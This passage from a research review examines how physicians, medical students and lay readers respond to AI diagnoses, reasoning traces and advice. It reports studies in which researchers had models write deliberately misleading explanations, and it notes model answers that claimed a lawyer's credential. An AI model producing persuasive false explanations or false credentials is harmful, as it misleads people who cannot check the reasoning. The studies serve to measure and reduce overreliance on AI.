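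Physicians given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the error-free group. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the reasoning score probably fell by about 28 points on those cases, twice the average. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the harm to those who read the advice may have been larger still.

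The course clearly did not make physicians immune. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it is unknown whether the course helped.

The trial also provides little evidence about seniority. The preregistration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists a comparison of the two randomised groups among its public outcomes, but no analysis by experience. Such an analysis would have been weak anyway, with only 22 physicians per group. Besides the final answer, the scoring covered plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps, so a physician could choose the right diagnosis and still lose points by repeating the model's flawed reasoning.

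A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to reduce this harm. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three cases again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored an average of 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

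The traffic light encouraged physicians to think, but it also gave them new information about which recommendations were wrong. They may have improved by following the colour, so the gain doesn't show that they became better at judging the reasoning themselves.

The average score can also hide a cost in rejected sound advice. Suppose, as an invented example, that the warnings lowered scores by 5 points on cases with sound advice. They would then have to raise scores by 20.2 points on flawed cases to produce the average gain of 7.6, because the two kinds were equally common. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same warnings would lower the average by about 2.5 points:

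(0.1 × 20.2) − (0.9 × 5) = −2.5

The researchers would need to report scores for the sound and flawed cases separately to show whether this happened. Separate scores from the earlier trial could also help show whether seeing errors made physicians distrust good advice. Both groups in that trial saw sound advice on three of the six cases, so lower scores on those three among the physicians who also saw errors would suggest that it did.

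### Students with little knowledge to draw on

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, studied 111 medical students who had finished their basic courses but not begun their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group of 37 received no explanations, another received correct AI explanations, and the third received misleading ones, which often started from accurate premises but reached a wrong conclusion.

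Solan (2026) reports in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* that the students' accuracy was 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. Teng and colleagues conclude that, for novices on this task, false explanations lower accuracy more than correct ones raise it.

The students without explanations seem to have been guessing. If each question had five options, guessing would produce 20% accuracy and put 25% of the errors on any given wrong option. The actual figures were 21% and 25%. This low baseline creates a floor effect, since misleading explanations could lower accuracy by at most 21 points.

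Counting how often students chose the wrong answer that an explanation promoted avoids this problem. Among students given misleading explanations, 91% of answers were wrong, and 70% of those errors were the promoted answer. They therefore chose the promoted answer about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. The misleading explanations raised that share by about 44 percentage points, although accuracy fell by only 12 points.

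The small effect of correct explanations is hard to explain, because students who followed misleading text to a particular option nearly two-thirds of the time should also have followed correct text to the right one. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest that ready-made answers can prevent learners from thinking actively, but passive readers would presumably accept a correct explanation too. The misleading explanations may have pointed more clearly to one option, even though, as Solan notes, both kinds had a similar length and format. If so, the asymmetry comes partly from the materials rather than from how novices respond to truth and falsehood.

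Correct and misleading explanations raised confidence by similar amounts, from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones when the explanations were correct, but about equally confident in both when the explanations were misleading.

The trial included no senior doctors, so it can't show how much experience would have helped. Comparing its results with the radiologists' would be misleading, because the radiologists saw errors GPT-4 made on its own, while the students saw errors that researchers had designed to persuade.

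### Seniority and the rejection of sound advice

Seniority protects doctors against wrong advice, but unevenly. Obviously wrong estimates barely harmed advanced residents, while very experienced radiologists lost 37 points when given wrong advice on ambiguous images. Knowledge seems to protect doctors best in cases where they can already reach a clear answer themselves and so least need the model.

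The harm from scepticism has received less attention. Spitzer and colleagues recorded how often radiologists failed to adopt a correct diagnosis from GPT-4. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning did so in 7.6% of the cases that GPT-4 got right, which lowered their accuracy by about six points. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists, so these radiologists gained less than six points by correcting its errors. Some of the failures were not real rejections, because the main analysis counted partly correct diagnoses, such as "metabolic toxicity" for manganese poisoning, as wrong.

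The loss may be larger when doctors have to consult the model themselves. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 attending and resident physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the trial tested neither explanation.

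None of these studies measured whether written reasoning changes the gap between junior and senior doctors in accepting wrong advice. The mammogram and resident studies compared levels of experience but showed no reasoning, while the trials with flawed recommendations or explanations did not compare levels of experience. Spitzer and colleagues showed reasoning to radiologists with different levels of experience and published their anonymised data, so other researchers could calculate how often each half of the sample adopted right and wrong diagnoses. But each radiologist saw only four or five wrong diagnoses in the two formats that matter most, the standard output and the step-by-step explanation. The estimated effect of reasoning on the gap would have a margin of error of about 25 points, so only a very large effect could be detected.

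## How lay readers respond to visible reasoning, and what added knowledge changes

Most direct comparisons of specialists and lay readers have used explanations of a few sentences. Among studies of the general public, two showed people complete traces from reasoning models. None of these studies recruited specialists, but they measure how lay readers respond to reasoning that they mostly cannot check. A few also varied what participants knew, or asked them to rate their own knowledge, which gives some indirect evidence about expertise.

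### Traces, summaries and two-sided arguments

Palod and colleagues gave each participant eight problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The model's answer was right for four and wrong for four. One group of about 25 people saw only the answer. Other groups of the same size also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, or a post-hoc explanation that argued for the answer. The last group saw a post-hoc explanation that argued both for and against the answer. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers, with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

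| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for full traces don't fit this conclusion. Compared with the answer alone, full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw full traces and people who saw two-sided arguments both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. When people saw no explanation,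 47.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong, the highest share in any condition.

The groups were too small to rank the formats. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference in d′ between any two groups has a margin of error of about ±0.5, larger than any gap in the table. The clearer result is that people who saw a trace, a summary or a one-sided argument still accepted at least half of the wrong answers.

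Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments, and they still accepted right answers more often than when they saw the answer alone. This is promising because the model also had to write objections to right answers, and those objections could have led readers to reject them.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided post-hoc explanations helpful, which a different model had written afterwards, but only 56.5% of the traces. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, yet their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). People may have taken a trace that was easy to follow as a sign that the answer was right, or those who already believed an answer may have rated its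 reasoning more generously.

### Lower scores with long traces

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 Americans to solve ten logic problems like those on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Everyone had help from a chatbot, which answered five of the problems correctly. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to see the answer.

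| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved, out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Two of the groups used the same model, so they provide the cleanest comparison. Adding a summary to GPT-5's answers raised trust significantly but made almost no difference to how many problems people solved. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that any form of reasoning would improve scores.

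The full-trace group solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups, but the length of the traces may not be the reason. GPT-5's full traces are hidden, so for this group the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model whose full traces are visible. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally well, but the models may still differ in style and in how convincing their mistakes are. The button was another difference, though the researchers argue that it should have helped people by giving them a chance to form their own answer first.

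People in the full-trace group did not notice that they were doing worse. Their estimates of their own scores were about the same as everyone else's, so their larger overestimate comes entirely from their lower scores. In all three groups, people were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and neither form of reasoning widened this gap.

Greater deference to the chatbot could explain the lower scores. Someone who copied all its answers would have scored 5, and the full-trace group came closest to that. In written comments, 35.3% of this group said the chatbot was their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group, but that difference could be due to chance. If deference is the cause, the harm depends on the model's accuracy, and the same deference to a model that was right nine times out of ten would have raised scores.

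### Stated certainty and missing steps

Readers who can't check an argument may still notice how confident it sounds. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the confidence of a model's reasoning separately from its quality. They gave 68 people six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model correctly answered no, with either sound or flawed reasoning. The flawed reasoning placed Miami in California, then placed it on the Atlantic and still reached the right conclusion. Some versions ended with a sentence expressing certainty in the reasoning, and others with a sentence expressing doubt.

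People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% of answers that expressed certainty, 84% of those that expressed doubt and 91% of those that did neither. One sentence about certainty therefore had at least as much influence as an error in the reasoning. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request.

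Acceptance was probably high throughout because the questions were easy. Many people know where Miami is and can accept the answer regardless of the reasoning. Some people noticed a real error in the reasoning and wrongly rejected the correct answer because of it. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations did not make this mistake, perhaps because they could judge the diagnosis separately from the explanation.

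In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked at which errors people notice. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. The researchers edited the rest to leave out a necessary step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

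| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row of the table shows how often people reported errors that were not there, which makes it possible to estimate their sensitivity to each kind of flaw. Sensitivity is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and only 0.7 for missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in the ordinary output of six models, so lay readers are worst at noticing the flaw they are most likely to meet. They may have thought some of the missing steps were too obvious to state.

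People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Park and colleagues point out that this does not show whether missing the error or agreeing with the verdict came first. People who agree with a verdict may look less hard for errors, and people who find an error may then reject the verdict.

People reported errors less often when the reasoning had a confident tone, in 40.5% of cases compared with 50.4% when the wording was tentative. Park and colleagues interpret this drop as weaker scrutiny, but the percentages combine sound and flawed reasoning, so the confident tone might have made people worse at finding errors or only less willing to report any, including errors that did not exist. The drop was largest for missing steps, which is some evidence that people did find fewer flaws.

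Tone did not change trust in Park and colleagues' experiment, although statements of certainty raised it in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The difference may come from the designs. Sun and colleagues put an explicit statement at the end of the reasoning and showed each person confident, doubtful and neutral versions, which made the contrast easy to notice. Park and colleagues changed individual words, such as "might" to "definitely", and showed each person a single example.

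### Information that the model lacks

These studies provide little evidence about what happens when readers know more. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this by giving people information the model did not have. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted whether each of 40 job candidates would be hired. For the first 20 candidates, they saw scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined who was hired.

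The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not have the personality score, and the researchers told participants so. Participants made an initial decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents for each correct one. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no reasoning, one paragraph of reasoning or a longer version with three separate reasons.

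| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | Gain in accuracy from first 20 to last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One paragraph | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three reasons | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People agreed with the AI less once they had the personality score, and their decisions became much more accurate. Both changes were smaller among those who saw the AI's reasoning. The longer version of the reasoning did not increase agreement significantly more than the single paragraph.

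"Crowds out" is a strong term for an effect this size. People who saw three reasons still improved about 82% as much as people who saw none. Seeing the reasoning also slightly improved people's decisions about the first 20 candidates, when the AI had the same information as they did. That left them less room to improve, which explains part of the shortfall.

The displayed reasoning was also more one-sided than a real trace. Chen, Gao and Liang had a model rewrite Gemini's raw reasoning as a short narrative with three reasons for the final decision. They told the model to write as if it were still working out the answer, but the result was closer to a post-hoc explanation. A real trace might have included doubts that would have made people more cautious.

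In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning still influenced people who had made a decision before seeing its recommendation. This matters for the dermatology study's advice that doctors should commit to a diagnosis first. Deciding first may still have reduced the influence, but the hiring experiment couldn't test this because every group made a first decision.

The researchers assigned the extra knowledge, and everyone received it at the same point. This is an advantage because people who know more in ordinary life also differ in many other ways. But the extra knowledge was a personality score, which differs from expertise because it gave people a reason to overrule the AI without revealing any mistake in its reasoning. That reasoning could be sound as far as education and experience went. An expert, such as a dermatologist looking at the asymmetrical mole, can reject a particular step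 in the model's argument. Specialists also often have to work out for themselves what a model has missed.

About 61% of the participants said they had hiring experience, so the researchers could compare them with the others. Such a comparison would provide little evidence about professional judgement, though, because an invented formula decided who was hired. Chen, Gao and Liang expect that real experts could rely on the AI less because they trust their own knowledge, or more if its reasoning contains impressive jargon from their field.

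### False facts and faulty logic

A false conclusion can rest on false facts, which take knowledge of the subject to detect, or on faulty logic, which does not. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, provide evidence on both. They asked 589 people to rate statements, including true and false news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). People then saw an AI's feedback and could change their ratings. Some saw only a label of "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

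The feedback was sometimes deliberately wrong. For a false headline, for example, the researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is true because" to produce a deceptive explanation. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points.

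The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if the label would have to be right whenever the explanation was true. In an invented example, a headline says that a city has banned cars. "The council passed a law against all cars" is a valid reason to call the headline true, even if there was no such law. "Cars cause pollution" is true but does not show that the city banned them.

Deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less convincing when their logic was invalid (p = 0.02). For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference. The first result suggests that lay readers can notice some faulty logic without knowing the subject. This ability doesn't help them with a valid argument from invented facts, where a specialist should have the greatest advantage.

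One weakness of this evidence is that each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones came with different headlines. Some headlines may simply have been easier to believe.

*Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), MIT Media Lab's public summary of the study, suggests that better reasoning skills could help protect people, but the study supports this only indirectly. Participants' scores on a short test of reflective thinking, similar to the printer puzzle in the dermatology study, did not significantly predict how well they resisted deceptive explanations. In the dermatology study, by contrast, people with higher scores were less deferential.

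### Self-rated knowledge

Danry and colleagues also asked people to rate their knowledge of each headline's topic. When the AI gave accurate labels without explanations, people who rated their knowledge higher had more accurate beliefs. When it gave wrong labels without explanations, self-rated knowledge made no detectable difference. But when a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, people who rated their knowledge higher believed the headline more, by 0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge (p = 0.02).

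This resembles overclaiming, and Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as an explanation. However, the result is one of many they tested, and the matching result for true headlines was not significant (p = 0.19). People also rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel more knowledgeable, as jargon did in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments.

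Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who said they carefully planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others (r = 0.18). The 39 participants who had taken the real LSAT did no better than the rest, solving an average of 5.56 problems compared with 5.95. That difference could be chance, and taking the exam once does not make someone a specialist.

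Palod and colleagues came closest to measuring knowledge of the task itself. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of AI answers they judged correctly.

| Participant's view of the problem | Answer only | Summary | Full trace | Arguments for and against |
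|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who were unsure of the solution did better with a full trace or two-sided arguments than with the answer alone, while people who said they knew it did worse. If this pattern is real, long explanations help readers who lack knowledge but can lead those who have it to abandon a correct judgement. The evidence is thin because few people claimed to know a solution. The figure of 63.6% probably comes from only 11 or 22 judgements. Different people also saw different formats, so those who claimed to know the answer may have been right more often in one group than in another.

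### Displays that make errors easier to find

Lay readers can get better at checking reasoning without learning more about the subject. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check solutions to school maths problems. One problem was to find a bathroom's floor area in square feet from the number of six-inch tiles along each side. Most of the solutions in the study's collection contained a planted error, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Each person checked ten solutions and had to identify the faulty step in any that were wrong.

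People who read ordinary text found 73.5% of the errors. The rate was 80.6% when buttons let readers move through the text one step at a time, 82.5% when the solution looked like computer code, and 85.6% when it was a diagram with arrows between the quantities. Readers also checked the diagram fastest, averaging 57.9 seconds per problem compared with 64.7 for ordinary text.

All three interactive displays also listed the key numbers from the problem and gave each quantity its own colour, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from interactivity. A display that merely made people more suspicious could also have done well, because nine in ten solutions were flawed. That explanation is less likely because participants also had to name the faulty step, and they couldn't locate it through suspicion alone.

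The problems required only school arithmetic, so the participants already had the knowledge they needed. The displays helped them apply it by making it easier to compare a number in the solution with the same number in the question. A better display would be less help to a lay reader judging the photograph of a mole, because they would still lack the medical knowledge to test GPT-4V's reasons.

### Adding specialists to these experiments

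The experiment by Palod and colleagues would be the easiest to extend because it already used real traces and equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Physics and maths teachers could try each problem themselves, then judge the same answers that the high-school graduates judged. Researchers could then look separately at the problems the teachers could not solve.

Such a study would need to be much larger than the original. Detecting a difference in d′ of 0.3 between specialists and lay readers would take about 150 people in each group, if each person judged four right and four wrong answers. To learn whether traces widen or narrow that difference, researchers would also need groups of specialists and lay readers who saw only the answers, with about 300 people in each of the four groups. Specialists are hard to recruit in such numbers, so giving each person more problems may be more practical.

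Specialists could also take part in a version of Park and colleagues' experiment set in their own field. Missing steps would be the most interesting flaw to test, because specialists know which steps an argument needs and may notice that one is absent, but may also fill the gap without realising that the model left it out. The sound examples would be just as important, because specialists who reported more errors in both sound and flawed reasoning might only be stricter than lay readers.

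Repeating the hiring experiment with a realistic task would show whether experienced professionals hold on to their own knowledge better than people who have just received a score. Showing some participants the model's reasoning in plain language and others the same reasoning in professional jargon would test both responses that Chen, Gao and Liang expect from experts.

Sun and colleagues' design could measure overcorrection directly, because it can pair a right answer with flawed reasoning. Using harder questions from the specialists' field, researchers could compare how often each group rejected right answers after reading sound reasoning, flawed reasoning or none. Specialists who noticed a flaw but still accepted the answer would be judging the answer separately from the reasoning. If specialists rejected right answers more often after reading flawed reasoning than after reading none,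 noticing the flaw would have made their decisions worse.

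## Ratings of the same answers by specialists and the public

In rating studies, people score how valid, trustworthy or complete an answer is, but this doesn't show whether they would act on their scores. However, researchers can hide or change the author's name while keeping the text the same, so that any change in scores can't be due to the quality of the text.

Ratings can also bunch at the top of the scale. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Preoperative Patient Education in Superior Capsular Reconstruction*, doctors and patients scored the same model-written answers about a shoulder operation. The three doctors gave every answer from Google's Gemini full marks for accuracy, so their accuracy scores cannot be used to rank those answers.

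### Medical answers with the source hidden

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from both the public and physicians in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, published in NEJM AI. The detailed figures come from the 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. The researchers took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, which newer models have long since replaced, answer the same questions.

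Four physicians, who knew that an AI had written the GPT-3 answers, rated whether each was accurate by choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as accurate if nobody chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe", and 56% met this standard. The rest included answers that no physician had marked "no" but three or four had marked "maybe".

The researchers recruited 300 lay people through Prolific for three experiments. In one, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The scores in the table run from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

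| | Doctors' answers | Accurate GPT-3 answers | Inaccurate GPT-3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

Lay readers rated accurate GPT-3 answers significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. The accurate GPT-3 answers scored higher than the inaccurate ones on all three measures, but not significantly. If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, d′ is about 0.5 and c about −1.4, which means that readers distinguished weakly between accurate and inaccurate answers and had a very lenient threshold for accepting them.

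The last two rows show why a high rating doesn't mean that people would rely on the answer. People said they would follow the advice, but also that they would look for more information, which might have exposed a mistake. They were also imagining themselves as the patient, not making decisions about an illness they had.

Six other physicians rated the doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing the source. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 3 for accuracy and for completeness, so each total could range from 3 to 9. The doctors' answers averaged 8.24 for accuracy and 7.43 for completeness, while GPT-3's averaged 8.11 and 7.23. Neither difference was significant, so the physicians did not share the public's preference for GPT-3.

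Clarity may explain this. Some of the HealthTap doctors wrote hurriedly, and one reply about taping an athlete's fingers contains misspellings such as "circulaiton". A physician can understand the medical content of a rough note, while a lay reader may mark it down because it is hard to follow. If so, expertise changes which features of a text affect a reader's rating. The evidence is only suggestive, because the public rated a selection of 90 answers and the two groups answered different questions about them.

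### How knowing the source changed physicians' ratings

Three of the original four physicians also rated the doctors' answers, again knowing the source. The table compares their average scores with those of the six physicians who did not know it.

| | Source hidden | Source known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of doctors' answers | 8.24 | 8.12 | −0.12 |
| Accuracy of GPT-3's answers | 8.11 | 7.00 | −1.11 |
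| Completeness of doctors' answers | 7.43 | 7.29 | −0.13 |
| Completeness of GPT-3's answers | 7.23 | 6.29 | −0.94 |

Physicians rated GPT-3's answers as less accurate than the other group did, by about as much as if one physician in three had always answered "maybe" instead of "yes". General strictness can't explain this gap, because the same physicians gave the doctors' answers nearly the same scores as the other group did.

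Shekar and colleagues conclude that experts are biased against AI, but only three physicians knew the source of the answers, and one or two with a low opinion of AI could have produced the result. The small p-value (p < 0.001) doesn't rule this out, because the test treats the 150 answers as the sample and ignores differences between physicians. The three physicians had also rated GPT-3's answers in an earlier round, when their job was to assess the AI's accuracy.

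The lower scores would be an overcorrection only if the answers deserved higher ones. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A physician who thought a colleague had written this could read it as harmless caution, but the same physician might notice that it misleads the patient if they were checking an AI's work. In that case the lower score would be more accurate than the scores from physicians who didn't know the source.

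Knowing the source seems to have led physicians to mark down most of GPT-3's answers by a similar amount. The standard deviation of its accuracy scores was 0.90 with the source known and 0.96 with it hidden. If physicians had looked harder and found errors in some answers, those answers should have scored well below the rest and widened the spread. The lower scores could still be fair, since GPT-3 often gave generic advice that a physician could reasonably call debatable.

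Any bias among the physicians would also weaken the study's main claim about the public, that lay readers trusted bad advice. The physicians who sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate knew that an AI had written them. If they were too harsh, some of the "inaccurate" answers were acceptable and lay readers were right to trust them.

### How source labels changed lay ratings

In another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, 100 lay people rated answers labelled as written by a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so many were false. The table shows average trust in these answers and, for comparison, in the unlabelled answers from the earlier experiment.

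| | No label | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" | "Doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 3.85 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 4.15 |
| Accurate GPT-3 answers | 4.26 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.55 |
| Inaccurate GPT-3 answers | 4.06 | 3.93 | 4.01 | 4.09 |

The AI label did little to reduce trust, while the doctor label raised it for everything except inaccurate answers. Lay people's views of whether an answer was valid barely changed. With or without the AI label, they called 95% of accurate GPT-3 answers valid, and 87% or 88% of inaccurate ones. But the physicians who knew the source gave GPT-3 clearly lower accuracy scores.

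The evidence that the doctor label has an effect is modest. Shekar and colleagues tested eight questions for each of the three kinds of answer. The labels had a significant effect in two of the 24 tests, and chance alone would produce about one. The labels had no significant effect on whether people said they would follow the advice.

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for legal advice. They gave lay people in the UK 18 short cases on traffic, planning and property law. Three lawyers, one for each area, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote advice on the cases. Each person saw half of the cases with a lawyer's advice and half with the model's, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

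| | Lawyers' advice | GPT-4o's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, 50 people | 6.74 | 7.23 |
| Source hidden, repeat with 78 people | 6.82 | 7.08 |
| Source shown, 50 people | 7.30 | 7.42 |

People preferred the model's advice when they did not know the source, and the repeat experiment confirmed this. When they knew the source, the difference was small and not significant. The gap shrank because the group that saw the source rated the lawyers' advice 0.56 points higher than the other group did, and the model's advice only 0.19 points higher. The professional title seems to have raised the lawyers' ratings, much as a famous name did for mathematical arguments. But the evidence that the label affected the two kinds of advice differently is weak (p = 0.04).

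Lay readers could have responded to the model's style without knowing that AI had written the advice. In a third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each piece of advice. If shown one text by a lawyer and one by the model, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The model's advice was shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but more complex. It scored 72 on a readability formula based on long words and long sentences, compared with 57 for the lawyers. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, which would resemble the effect of jargon on circular explanations. Complexity can't be the only explanation, because lay readers in the medical study preferred answers they found easier to understand. The lawyers were also unused to giving one-paragraph advice, so the comparison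 may favour a model that writes polished short texts on demand.

Three of the model's 18 answers began with words such as "As a lawyer". The researchers removed these openings only for the guessing experiment, so some of the unlabelled advice came with a false credential. These credentials probably explain little of the preference, because the three answers would each have needed an advantage of nearly three points to account for the whole difference of 0.49 points.

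Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate. Lawyers wrote half of it but rated none of it, so the study can't show whether specialists would have preferred the same texts or whether the public's preference was a mistake.

In one case, a specialist might have noticed a problem with the name of the law. A man had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law" after his car got stuck on a speed bump. GPT-4o accepted that name and described an offence of obstructing the road. The lawyer inferred that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, where section 5 concerns breaches of local traffic orders. Both answers read well, and a lay reader would have no reason to question the law's name.

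### Experience and physicians' preferences

Training might also change which qualities people value within a profession. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physicians from several continents to rank unlabelled answers to patients' questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians reply. For each question, participants ranked a physician's reply and answers from GPT-4 and Meta AI, with 1 as the best rank.

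GPT-4 had an average rank of 1.63, Meta AI 1.83 and the physicians 2.53. GPT-4's answer beat the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons. Participants preferred the models' answers even though they may have guessed which ones these were, since the invitation had said the study would compare physicians with AI.

Experience made no visible difference to the rankings. The nine participants with more than 15 years in practice gave the physicians' replies an average rank of 2.62, close to the overall figure. With about 27 rankings from this group, the margin of error is roughly ±0.3. That margin is narrow enough to show that these nine did not prefer the physicians' replies, but too wide to detect a moderate effect of experience. The regional comparisons are weaker still, since Europe had only one participant.

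The ranking also can't show which qualities the physicians valued. A junior doctor who liked GPT-4's neat layout and a senior one who liked its medical content would both have ranked it first. Brooks and colleagues suggest that fluency, organisation and formatting may explain the preference, and acknowledge that participants may have understood "preference" in different ways.

Separate scores for each quality are more informative than a single overall score. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. The model's answers scored higher than the physicians' by 1.1 points for completeness and 0.9 for empathy, but only 0.2 for clarity. Collecting the same kinds of scores from junior and senior doctors could show whether experience changes which qualities they value. Researchers would still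 need to vary each quality separately, because a reader who likes an answer for one reason may rate it highly on everything.

### Specialists grading AI-written proofs

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter test of what specialists notice, since a proof with a serious gap fails however well it reads. In two large projects, specialists graded proofs written by language models. Neither project included lay readers, so their results don't show how specialists and the public differ.

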